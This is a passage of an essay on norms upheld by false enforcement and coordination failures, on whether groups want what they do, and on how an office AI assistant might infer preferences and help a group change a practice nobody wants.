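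They tested this in two online experiments with a total of 1,083 Americans. Participants read about six new college students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. Student 5 said it should, and the other five said it should not. The organizer then announced that two students had supported a ban in an anonymous questionnaire, so one of the other five was hiding his opinion. In the first experiment, student 5 added that he was fairly sure who it was. In the second, he did not say this, and the students had never met before.

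Participants then read what student 6 did. In some versions, the organizer asked him to assess the others' opinions, and he either called student 5's opinion "not valid at all" or called all the opinions equally valid. In another version, he attacked student 5's opinion without being asked. In the last, he stayed silent. Participants rated how likely it was that student 6 had secretly supported the ban, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

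| What student 6 did | Student 5 hinted that he knew | No hint |
|---|---|---|
| Criticized student 5 when asked | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| Called all opinions equally valid when asked | 6.74 | 6.32 |
| Criticized student 5 without being asked | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| Stayed silent when nobody had asked | 4.77 | 5.47 |

The results in the first two rows replicate, in a much larger sample, Willer and his coauthors' finding about observers. When people have to give an opinion, those who criticize the dissenter look sincere, and those who refuse seem to agree with him.

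The other two rows show when criticism backfires. After student 5's hint, student 6 looked more suspicious if he criticized student 5 unasked than if he stayed silent. A silent student could have missed the dissent or thought it unimportant, so people wondered why the critic spoke up. Without the hint, student 6 had less reason to cover anything up, and his criticism aroused no extra suspicion. In two of Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's three wordings, it made him look significantly more sincere than silence did.

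Speaking at all while someone is about to be exposed may cause some of the suspicion. In a follow-up test with the same threat of exposure, a student who interrupted to say how much he was enjoying the session aroused even more suspicion than one who criticized the dissenter. So criticism may have hidden a student better than idle talk, though not as well as silence.

These results limit the 2005 explanation. Tom has the most to gain from looking sincere when people are already wondering who wants to go home, but if he makes his remark then without being asked, they may wonder whether he does. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan suggest that people may therefore enforce norms less often than one would expect. But they measured only how observers judged a fictional student, so they can't say whether real people hold back for this reason.

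The wine and text experiments don't settle this either, because all their participants had to grade the dissenter. They show that people will enforce a norm falsely when asked for their opinion, but not that they will do so unasked. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's replication concerns observers, so it doesn't test whether people enforce falsely.

The two accounts may still be compatible. As more people criticize a dissenter, staying silent becomes harder to explain. If five colleagues have commented on Maria's early departure and then look at Tom, they are in effect asking for his opinion. In the model, the first to speak are true believers, who have nothing to hide. This may partly explain why people kept denouncing one another in purges such as the Cultural Revolution, even though denunciation itself aroused suspicion. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan leave open why enforcement continued there, but suggest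 that people may not always have understood the risk or acted strategically.

### Punishment that keeps a wasteful practice going

In the experiments on wine and text, participants criticized others only by grading them. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) studied punishment that cost money in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. They adapted a standard game in which group members can contribute to a common fund. Normally the fund grows, so everyone gains if everyone contributes. The researchers changed the returns so that contributing either brought the group no benefit or made it poorer.

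Each group of four played 20 rounds. In every round, each member received 30 units of money and could contribute up to 20. In the wasteful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.8 units, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2 overall. In the neutral version, each unit contributed paid 0.25 units to every member, so the group neither gained nor lost.

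In some groups, members could also punish someone by paying one unit to take three units away from them. The table gives the average contribution per person in each round.

| Effect of contributions on the group | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Wasteful | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the 116 people who could punish, 83 did so at least once. People who contributed more than the others in their group did most of the punishing, and those who contributed less received most of it. In the wasteful version, the extra contributions cost each person 10.8 units over the whole game, not counting what people spent on punishment or lost to it. Members could not easily take revenge, because the computer gave everyone a new label each round and did not reveal who had punished whom.

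This shows that a group can use punishment to maintain a practice that leaves it worse off, but not that the punishers disliked the practice. In a second experiment, 115 other people read the instructions and judged how appropriate each contribution was. They earned money for choosing the most common answer, so their answers reflect what they thought others would say. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate.

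Many of the punishers may therefore have sincerely believed that everyone should contribute. Abbink and his coauthors suggest that people carried over a norm of fairness or generosity from ordinary life, where sharing usually helps. If so, this was true enforcement of a harmful norm that was not necessarily unpopular.

The difference matters when someone tries to end such a practice. If Tom criticizes Maria only to protect himself, he may stop once he no longer fears the others. If he thinks it's unfair that she goes home while others work, he will probably continue even after learning that everyone would prefer to leave at six. Someone would have to persuade him that his staying late doesn't help the others.

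Punishment may also affect what people think the norm is. Thirty people in the second experiment each saw how a group that could punish had played the wasteful version. The more punishment they saw, the more harshly they judged contributing nothing. The groups that punished more may have differed in other ways, so the punishment may not have caused the harsher judgments. But if it did, Maria could take Tom's remark as a sign that the office believes in late evenings, even if he made it only to hide that he doesn't believe in them himself.

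People can also sustain a wasteful practice by rewarding those who follow it. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that group members contributed more to a fund that was inefficient for the group when they could reward one another. In the office, colleagues who praise Maria for staying may keep her there as effectively as Tom does, and she is less likely to resent them.

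## Does the group want what it does?

An office where people praise those who stay and criticize those who leave seems to want its workers at their desks at seven, whatever Maria and her colleagues want. A group preference is a preference that someone ascribes to the group itself. If a group can prefer something its members don't, a survey showing that all thirty workers would rather go home doesn't prove that the office is acting against its own preference.

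Whether a group wants what it does depends on what a group preference is. It could be a summary of what the members prefer, the result of the group's decision procedure, something the members have jointly committed to, or the aim that best explains how the group behaves. Each definition works well for some groups and badly for others.

### Adding up the members' preferences

In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that when we say what a group thinks or wants, we are indirectly talking about its members. Saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means saying that all or most workers are. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls such a summary an aggregate attitude, which has to be produced by some rule, such as majority voting. On this view, if all thirty members of a group privately oppose late evenings, the group does not want them, because no fair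 rule could turn thirty opposing votes into a preference for late evenings.

The rule still has to be applied to the right preferences, and the games with Maria and Tom suggest that conditional preferences are the wrong ones. As long as everyone stays until eight, each of the thirty prefers to stay, so adding up their conditional preferences gives a unanimous vote for late evenings. But in the coordination game, each prefers to leave at six once everyone else does, so the same method gives a unanimous vote for whichever pattern the office is already in.

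Private preferences can also mislead. Flatmates who would secretly leave their own pans in the sink may still want a clean kitchen. Outcome preferences are the natural ones to add up when judging what a group wants, because they compare whole patterns of behavior.

When members disagree, what the group wants also depends on the rule for combining their preferences. Suppose thirteen of the thirty workers would like everyone to stay until 8 p.m., nine until 7 p.m. and eight until 6 p.m. The office prefers 8 p.m. if the most popular time wins and 7 p.m. if the median wins. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure used to find it.

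People may also misstate their preferences to influence the result. If the most popular time wins, the eight workers who want six o'clock can't get it, but by asking for seven they can beat the thirteen who want eight. The median rule gives people no such reason to lie, at least under plausible assumptions. List points out that any count of attitudes has to rely on what people say or do, since nobody can look into other people's minds. Counting what the family in Coleman said would give four votes for Abilene, though all four were privately against going.

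This matters little when every member opposes a practice, because the usual rules then give the same result. A more serious objection is that groups have to answer more than one question, and a group's answers can contradict each other even when each member's answers are consistent.

### Groups that decide by a procedure

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. One member opposes higher taxes and would pay for more defense spending by cutting other spending. Another also opposes higher taxes, but would cut defense and spend the money elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but majority voting commits the party to spending more on everything without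 raising taxes.

Nobody would blame the general public if an opinion poll found the same combination of views, but a party with such a program would be ridiculed. The party therefore has to let its earlier votes decide the later one or reverse one of those earlier votes, and either way it adopts a position that most of its members reject.

Philip Pettit thinks that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way can have beliefs and intentions of its own. He and Christian List developed the idea in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they hold that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how things should be, and be able to act when the two don't match.

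A group must also be able to pursue its goals when circumstances change. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A club or a company has procedures for deciding what to do in a new situation.

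The members have to go along with these procedures knowingly, though perhaps unwillingly, like someone who takes an exploitative job to avoid starving. They can't vote on every procedure, so Pettit allows that they endorse some of them by not using a power to leave or object that everyone knows they have. Maria's silence about the late evenings is weak evidence that she endorses them if she could lose a promotion by objecting. Even if her silence did count as endorsement, the office never had a procedure that produced the practice.

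### A conclusion that every member rejects

A group that follows a procedure can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with, as another of Pettit's examples shows. Employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay raise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if three premises are true: the danger is serious (p), the protection would be effective (q), and the loss of pay would be bearable (r). Three of them vote as follows.

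| | p: serious danger | q: effective protection | r: bearable loss | Give up the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each accepts two premises and rejects the third, so each opposes giving up the raise. If they vote directly on the raise, they keep it, three to none. But if the chair takes a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results, every premise passes two to one. The group then accepts "p and q and r", which all three members reject, and gives up the raise. Pettit notes that when the chair announces this decision, no member yet intends the group to carry it out; they form that intention because the group has decided.

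This can be a sensible way to decide. Suppose that each employee is right about any one premise 80 percent of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand. Going only by her own judgment, employee A should put the chance that all three premises are true at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 13 percent. Then she learns how the others voted. On each premise, the one "no" cancels one "yes" and leaves a single "yes", so each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

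The three votes together therefore support the conclusion better than any one member's judgments do. But if each employee is right only 70 percent of the time, the conclusion has a 34 percent chance of being true, and the procedure leads the group to accept something that is probably false. With electrocution at stake, a 34 percent chance might still justify the expense.

The calculation treats all three premises as questions of fact that the employees are trying to answer correctly. That assumption fits the danger and the protection better than the loss of pay. If C voted "no" on the last premise because she couldn't pay her rent, the other two votes don't make the loss bearable for her. When a premise is about the members' own welfare, each member knows more about her own case than the majority does, and unanimous opposition should count for more.

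A group judgment that no member shares also depends on all three employees voting honestly on the premises, even though they dislike the conclusion. Employee A can save her raise by claiming that the danger is slight, because the first premise then fails by two to one. B and C could each do the same by voting against a premise they accept.

The employees might also wonder why they should do something they all oppose. Pettit suggests treating each vote as provisional. If a new vote conflicts with earlier ones, the members discuss which vote to reverse. They might decide to give up the raise after all, or look again at the wiring and conclude that the danger is not serious. In a well-run group, unanimous opposition is a good reason to reconsider a decision, though not proof that it was wrong.

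Some critics deny that such cases show that groups have minds. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) rejects List and Pettit's argument that group agency can't be reduced to the agency of individuals, and questions the assumption that all agency is rational. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory concerns how to design institutions, not what kinds of things exist. If the critics are right, the employees just have a rule whose results they accept, though that would still distinguish them from the family in Coleman.

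### Why the trip to Abilene is different

The family also did something that every member opposed. But the employees said what they really thought about each premise, and the decision followed from their answers. The family's only question was whether they would enjoy the trip, and all four misled the others about it.

The family would therefore have stayed home if each of them had known what the others privately thought. The employees, however, could learn that all three of them opposed giving up the raise and still defend the decision by pointing to the votes on the premises.

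The family arguably had a procedure too, since someone made a suggestion and the others had a chance to object. It failed because it was meant to find out what people wanted and didn't. The employees' procedure did combine their judgments about the premises, as it was supposed to. But if they had called the danger serious only to please one another, their decision would have had the same fault as the family's.

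But honesty alone is not enough. If each family member had sincerely voted in a secret ballot to take the trip for the sake of the other three, their votes would still have rested on wrong guesses about what the others wanted. The employees' votes, by contrast, rest on what they know about wiring and wages, so learning one another's views of the raise gives them no direct reason to change their answers.

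The research project at Ozyx is a harder case, because the three managers who privately expected it to fail voted for it at a formal budget meeting. In Pettit's account, a group's authorized voice creates its attitudes instead of reporting them, so a group can't excuse itself by claiming it was misled about its own mind. By that standard, Ozyx did intend to continue the project.

This is the strongest objection to finding a group's preferences in its procedure, because decisions that members reach through fear and flattery will also count as what the group wants. List and Pettit can reply that an agent must form its beliefs reliably, at least in normal conditions, and that Ozyx did not, since the research manager slanted his reports. On this view, the company had the intention but based it on unreliable beliefs. That seems fair, but it means that knowing what an organized group wants doesn't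 settle whether anyone should help the group get it.

### Joint commitment

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert proposes that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it, with no formal procedure needed, and that a group can have preferences in a similar way. Townsend describes Gilbert's example of Mark, who says that a defensive war is justified although he privately disagrees, and Roz, who assents without believing it either. By letting the claim stand as their shared view, they make it true that "we believe" it. Conversely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* mentions a philosophy department whose members all think that eating meat is immoral but are afraid to say so. Gilbert uses the case to argue that an opinion all the members hold need not be the group's. By her account, the family probably did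 want to go to Abilene once everyone had said yes. The main objection is that Roz and Mark have only agreed to treat a claim as theirs, which is different from believing it. A joint commitment may explain why the mother-in-law would have found it awkward to back out at the car door, but it is no reason to think the trip was good for the family.

### Judging a group by its behavior

An observer could also judge what a group wants only by what it does, ignoring what its members think and say. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for making sense of a system by treating it as if it were pursuing a goal. By this standard, a group would want whatever goal best predicts its behavior. But if every steady pattern of behavior counts as something the group wants, a group could hardly ever keep up a practice it didn't want.

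*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, which defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it will change the price if it learns that customers have become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, since it will not change if the pipe gets wider.

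Similar experiments can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on slippery ice that heads for the square that probably has cheese. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse learns to aim for the opposite square. But if its position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, which shows that it wanted to reach the square only for the cheese. By the same test, Maria wants to be at her desk at seven only for the sake of her standing at work.

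The color experiment in San Diego comes close to testing a group in the same way. Once everyone preferred green, the whole group would have gained the same amount by switching regardless of the penalty for mismatched choices, because nobody is penalized when everyone matches. A single person choosing for all twenty would therefore have switched with either penalty. The actual groups mostly switched when the penalty was low and never when it was high. Their choices followed the risk to each participant more closely than the gain to the group, which suggests that the participants were agents and the group was not.

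The family does better on this test, because Kenton and colleagues require that an agent know about the changed effects before anyone judges its response. If the family had known that nobody would enjoy the trip, they would have stayed at home. Their behavior is best explained by a wish to please one another, which the trip failed to satisfy. Similarly, taking the wrong umbrella by mistake doesn't mean that someone wants another person's umbrella.

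The test's main weakness is that its result depends on how the observer describes the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a machine learning system made up of a critic, which predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only to predict well, and the actor only to follow the critic's ratings. But if the observer describes the system as a single agent, it is trying to obtain reward, a goal that neither part has.

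Their method can also make a group look more unified than it is. It wrongly classifies a person and a robot as one agent when they share the same goal. In the office, an observer who records when each worker leaves will find thirty people protecting their careers, but if the observer records only how many desks are occupied, they might find a single agent, the office, that wants its desks full. The test can't determine which description to use.

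### Four cases compared

When a group criticizes people for breaking a norm, that is weak evidence that the group has a purpose, because a thermostat also corrects deviations. It switches on the heater whenever the room gets too cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, though they do count the thermostat together with its designers, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler.

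False enforcement works much like the thermostat alone. Tom's remark about half days sends Maria back to her desk whether or not her evening work helps anyone. If the manager had introduced the late hours to get more done, and would end them if they stopped having that effect, the office and manager together might pass the test. But the purpose would then be the manager's, and nobody designed the practice in Maria's office.

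Whether members correct one another is therefore less informative than whether a practice lasts once people know one another's private views and whether it changes once it serves no purpose. The next table covers all three questions for four unwanted or doubtful practices and, for comparison, for the employees' vote.

| Case | Does it survive publishing private views? | Does it correct deviation? | Does it adapt when it serves no purpose? |
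|---|---|---|---|
| The trip to Abilene | No | Nobody deviated | Yes, once the family knows |
| Campus drinking | Mostly | Perhaps, if students fear seeming dull | Unknown, since many students still benefit from it |
| A known coordination failure | Often, if going first is costly | Yes, through what a lone deviator loses | Not without a way to move together or a change in payoffs |
| A norm with false enforcement | Depends on what people learn | Yes, through criticism | No, while the criticism continues |
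| The employees' vote | It can | Yes, if members hold one another to it | Yes, if new facts change a vote on a premise |

For false enforcement, the answer can depend on exactly how many members dislike the norm. If a published survey finds that all thirty workers would rather leave at six, Tom can no longer pass for someone who believes in late evenings, so he loses his reason to criticize Maria. If it finds that twenty-seven would, he can still pass for one of the other three. He then has the same reason to criticize her as before, and perhaps a stronger one if people begin to wonder who the three are.

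The four accounts imply different conclusions about whether each group wants what it does. The conclusions below are inferences, and the accounts' defenders might dispute some of them.

| Case | Sum of outcome preferences | Decision procedure | Joint commitment | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip to Abilene | No | No, one casual agreement is not enough | Probably yes | No, the family was misinformed |
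| Campus drinking | Unknown | No, students don't decide as a body | Perhaps among some friends | No clear common aim |
| A known coordination failure | No | No | Perhaps, if members treat it as a rule | No |
| A norm with false enforcement | No, if most members oppose it | Only if the group formally adopted it | Probably yes | No, unless someone designed it for a purpose |

The joint commitment account is the only one on which the group tends to have a preference in these cases. Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* also applies the idea to social conventions and rules, so a norm that members openly enforce would probably qualify. The account fits Maria's situation well when Tom criticizes her, since he speaks as if they had all agreed to stay. But it relies on what people have said and done in front of one another, and in false enforcement they say and do these things under pressure. The resulting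 commitment is therefore no better evidence of what the group would choose than the pressure itself.

The other accounts mostly agree, for different reasons, that these groups don't want what they do, so the conclusion is fairly secure for the family and for a coordination failure that everyone recognizes. It is less certain for a norm upheld by false enforcement, because the group may have adopted the norm properly in the past. Suppose a college voted for an honor code thirty years ago and its students now report one another only out of fear. Under List and Pettit's account, the code may still be the college's own until someone changes it, though the members could reasonably ask for another vote.

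Campus drinking is the most doubtful case, although psychologists have studied it more than the others. The surveys didn't measure how much drinking students wanted on campus, so nobody can add up their preferences. Students keep drinking after they learn one another's views, but each may have their own reasons, so this doesn't show that the campus wants it. There may be no group preference, only students who disagree about how much drinking they want around them.

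List's distinctions also help explain why a group can stay in a coordination failure after everyone has heard the survey results. Besides aggregate attitudes, List describes common attitudes, which all members hold and know they all hold, and corporate attitudes, which belong to a group that can act as an agent. When the manager reads the survey aloud, the office acquires a common attitude against late evenings, but it still has no way of deciding anything as a group. The groups in the San Diego poll came closer to having one, because they could choose a color together and then act on the result.

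## Should an AI system respect the behavior or help to change it?

Suppose Maria's company gives the office an AI assistant that books meetings, drafts messages and answers questions about how the team works. All thirty workers would like to leave at six but have no way to decide this together, and the assistant can hardly avoid affecting whether they do. Booking calls for seven o'clock makes the late evenings harder to escape, while telling everyone that their colleagues would rather go home may end the late evenings altogether.

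### What a system learns from conduct

Many AI systems infer what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, which assumes that people mostly pick the option they value more but sometimes slip:

probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected value of the choice)

A higher β means fewer slips. If β is 1 and there are two options, the difference in their value is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Maria stayed until eight on 98 of the last 100 evenings, so the odds are 49 to 1, and the assistant infers that staying is worth about 3.9 units more to her than leaving. If her colleagues did the same, the assistant would count three thousand evenings as evidence that the office likes to work late.

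The estimate describes Maria's conditional preference well enough, but the assistant makes a mistake when it uses the estimate to answer a different question, such as which hours would suit the office best. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. What people say is not much more reliable as evidence of their values, since they also speak under social pressure. If Tom tells a meeting that commitment matters to him, the transcript will make it look as if he believes in working late.

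A better model would separate the norm from the desire. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compares several ways norms might affect what people do. They might act alongside a person's desires, change those desires, or do both. If they act alongside her desires, the 3.9 units are the sum of what Maria wants and the pressure on her, but the assistant can't tell from her evenings in the office how much comes from each. It would need to see what she does without the pressure. If she stops at six nine times out of ten when she works from home and nobody can tell, then working late is worth −2.2 to her (the natural logarithm of 1/9), and the pressure in the office must be worth about 6.1.

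This calculation gives only her private preference, which may differ from the pattern she would choose for everyone. It also fails if the norm has already changed her desires, because she would then work late at home too, and the assistant would detect no pressure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish social influences that are merely convenient to follow from those that are part of what a person cares about, such as a parent's concern for a child. They argue that a model in which preferences depend on other people's preferences can represent both kinds, but can't be used to determine which influences are appropriate. They conclude that an assistant should follow standards for good assistance that the people affected have agreed on, instead of simply matching preferences. But according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), most of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values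 never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

An assistant that learns from past conduct may also hold its users back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal assistant. At every step, the assistant's picture of its user moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values. The user moves a fraction α of the way toward that picture, and a fraction w of the way toward the values that suit present conditions. Those conditions change by v per step. If one ignores chance and differences between users, their equations imply that users eventually trail the conditions by

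(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v at 0.01 and w at 0.1, people without an assistant trail by 0.1. With an assistant and α at 0.2, they trail by 0.5 if it learns slowly (λ = 0.05), but by only 0.14 if it learns quickly (λ = 0.5). An assistant that learned Maria's habits under a strict manager might therefore keep filling her evenings long after that manager left. The model assumes that assistants influence their users in this way, so it can't show how strong the effect is in practice. It also counts fitting in with present conditions as a benefit, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting them can be morally necessary.

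### The argument for helping the group

The argument that the assistant should help the office change rests on three premises:

1. Every member would choose a different pattern of behavior for the group.
2. The members keep to the present pattern only because they don't know what the others want, or because moving first is costly.
3. Removing that obstacle overrides nobody.

The first premise rests on an old idea in economics and philosophy, that what counts is what people would prefer if they were better informed. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from the "true" ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without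 helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would have decided if he had known where the diamond was.

Fred and the family in Coleman lacked one fact, but Maria might stay at the office tonight even if she knew everything about her colleagues. Giving one person at a time better information therefore doesn't reveal a coordination failure, so the assistant has to ask what each person would choose for the whole office.

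Yudkowsky's main proposal does consider people together. He wanted a future AI far more capable than humans to act on the wishes that humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. His terms are also useful on a smaller scale, such as Maria's office, especially "distance", which measures how hard it would be to explain an inferred wish to the person who supposedly has it. Maria would agree at once that she'd like everyone to leave at six, so the distance is short.

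The first premise is rarely true of every member. If three of the thirty like the evenings, someone has to weigh their loss against the others' gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain assumptions about rationality and shared beliefs, a system that prefers whatever everybody prefers must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. When all thirty agree, the weights make no difference. With equal weights and a gain of 2 for each of the twenty-seven, as in the coordination game, the change is worthwhile unless the other three lose more than 18 each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a sum is the right standard and prefer to ask what people could agree to. Under that standard, the three could hardly insist that the other twenty-seven keep coming, though they might fairly ask to go on using the building.

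The second premise holds for the family and for a true coordination failure. It fails for students who drink because they enjoy it, and for offices where someone would stay behind to outshine the rest. The third premise is plausible as long as the assistant only gives people information or a chance to act together, since Maria can still stay if she wants to. But a change may harm someone even if it overrides nobody, and the people in the office can't unlearn what they have learned about each other.

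### Reasons to leave the practice alone

One objection is that the assistant won't know what people privately want. Surveys can exaggerate both hidden opposition and people's ignorance of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the ratings people give an AI system's answers during its training often express no real preference, so researchers should check what the ratings mean before combining them. Likewise, an office worker may make up an opinion on the spot when asked over lunch whether the whole office should leave at six.

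This is a good reason not to act on a guess, but it doesn't justify assuming that the workers want the late evenings. Their conduct is also poor evidence of what they want, for a known reason. The assistant can ask more carefully, for example by describing what would happen to deadlines and asking again a week later.

Another objection is that a practice may be useful in ways nobody in the group has noticed. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) study "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They argue that such rules help members see whether a group enforces its rules.

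Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that her colleagues are strict and object to 90 percent of violations, or lenient and object to only 10 percent. After seeing them object to one violation, she puts the chance that they are strict at 90 percent, and after two at about 99 percent. If the only rule is against padding expenses and someone breaks it once a year, she needs two years to become that confident. If there is also a pointless dress code that someone breaks every week, she needs only two weeks, provided she assumes that people who enforce the dress code would also enforce the rule on expenses.

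Enforcing a rule that has no direct benefit may also give a group practice in enforcing useful ones. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues published a simulation in which artificial agents had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry that harmed them only later. They learned this better when other agents punished those who ate it, and the group did better still when it also punished eating a harmless berry. The extra rule gave the agents more practice at enforcement, which they needed before they could learn to comply.

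Neither result gives much reason to keep the late evenings. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a forerunner of Köster's study, notes that the 2018 argument concerns silly rules that impose a small enough burden. If thirty people each stay two extra hours, their rule takes up sixty hours an evening, and newcomers could learn as much from a dress code. Office workers also already know how to criticize a colleague, whereas Köster's agents had to learn from scratch. If Tom criticizes Maria only to look sincere, his remark is weak evidence that he'd report a false expense claim.

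But the assistant may not know what a practice is for, and the workers may not either. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating rules as stored results of agreements that people made, or would have made, for a reason. An "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer apply once the emergency is over. Perhaps the office once had customers in another time zone who called at seven. The assistant could look for such a reason, and the workers could try leaving at six for a month before the office gives up the old hours.

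People may also approve of their own conformity. A man who would rather skip his family's Sunday dinners may think that a decent son goes anyway, and would object if an assistant got him out of them. This is a reason not to rely on private preferences, but a weaker reason not to ask people whether they want the whole practice to continue, since he can say that he does. If everyone at the table says that they come only for the others, they may at least want to know that.

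Finding out what people think can expose those who disagree, even if the assistant reports only an anonymous total. If it reports that all thirty people want to leave at six, the manager knows Maria's answer. Totals published just before and just after someone joins the team may reveal the newcomer's answer.

Each worker could instead privately toss two coins and give the opposite of her true answer if both land heads. Nobody who sees Maria's answer can then be sure of her opinion. If twenty-seven of the thirty workers want to leave, about twenty-one will say so (three quarters of the twenty-seven and a quarter of the other three), and the assistant can work back to an estimate of twenty-seven. The estimate will typically be off by nearly five people, which is accurate enough to show a majority. In a family of four, it will typically be off by nearly two, which makes the method almost useless.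 The workers also have to trust the assistant, which belongs to their employer.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a system able to declare what a group "really" wants can justify nearly anything, since it may attribute the members' protests to social pressure. Yudkowsky warned about this in 2004. He thought people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at guessing and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helpers should accept that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences could succeed by shaping what they come to want.

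Political philosophers have had the same worry about governments. Muldoon (2018), in *Understanding Norms and Changing Them*, considers how far a state should go in changing its citizens' norms, given that officials can abuse their authority. But he also takes seriously John Stuart Mill's view that social norms can coerce people, in which case a state may sometimes have to design new ones. Because this is complicated, Muldoon suggests focusing on deliberation, as Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, recommended.

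Mill's point is also the best defense of intervention by the assistant, because refusing to intervene leaves Maria under pressure from her colleagues' remarks. But that argument justifies only steps that the workers can see, refuse and reverse, such as asking them a question but not deciding the answer for them.

### Matching the action to the cause

The assistant could go along with the practice, ask members privately what they want, publish an anonymous total, offer a pledge that binds only if enough people sign, or act directly on what it infers they want. Which of these helps depends on why the practice continues.

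| Cause of the behavior | What the assistant could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members misjudge one another | Ask privately, then publish an anonymous total | People may not believe the total, or it may expose someone |
| The group is about to make one decision that nobody has questioned | Ask each member privately before carrying it out | People may answer for the others' sake |
| Everyone knows, but going first is costly | Offer a conditional pledge | The required number may be too low to protect signers or too high to reach |
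| Each member would gain by breaking an agreement | Suggest new incentives to whoever sets them | A pledge alone would soon collapse |
| Members criticize others to look sincere | Publish a total and propose a date for everyone to change | Unless the total is unanimous, critics can still pass for believers |
| Most members like the practice, or have their own reasons for it | Go along with it | A minority may still need help |

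Asking members privately is a sensible first step in nearly every row of the table, because the assistant usually won't know the cause of the behavior. It should ask what each person would choose for the group, what they think the others would choose, and what they expect to happen if they went first. Sharing the total of the first answers may be enough if members are far off about what the others would choose, but it adds little if they are accurate.

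A conditional pledge makes it less risky to go first. Maria promises to leave at six next Monday if enough others do, and the assistant keeps the names secret unless enough people sign. The number is hard to choose. In the example based on Brock and Durlauf's model, an office of thirty needs five signatures if leaving has a private value of 6, and twelve if the value is 2. If the assistant asks for five when the value is really 2, the signers will be worse off. Requiring twenty-eight would protect them, but the pledge would fail if three people like staying late. Requiring fifteen would work with either value.

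Whether a solution works also depends on how the workers see staying late. University at Buffalo (2025) quotes the philosopher Justin Bruner, who developed a framework for norm change with Muldoon, as saying that even well-crafted revisions to a rule will fail if they don't fit the mental framework behind it. If people see staying late as loyalty to overworked colleagues, a pledge to leave will seem like abandoning them, so the assistant would do better to start with the workload.

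Acting directly on an inferred wish is the riskiest option, but it can be reasonable when the step is small, open and easy to undo. For example, the assistant could stop suggesting seven o'clock for meetings and tell everyone about the change. Anyone who wants a meeting at seven could still book one. Telling the manager that Maria wants to go home, based on when she logs off at home, would be harder to justify because she couldn't undo the disclosure.

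Yudkowsky proposed a similar asymmetry, in which preventing an outcome takes less agreement than steering people toward a particular one. If Harvey's father-in-law had asked an assistant to book a table in Abilene, the assistant could have asked each person whether they felt like going before booking it. It would have needed much better evidence to book something else.

### AI systems as mediators

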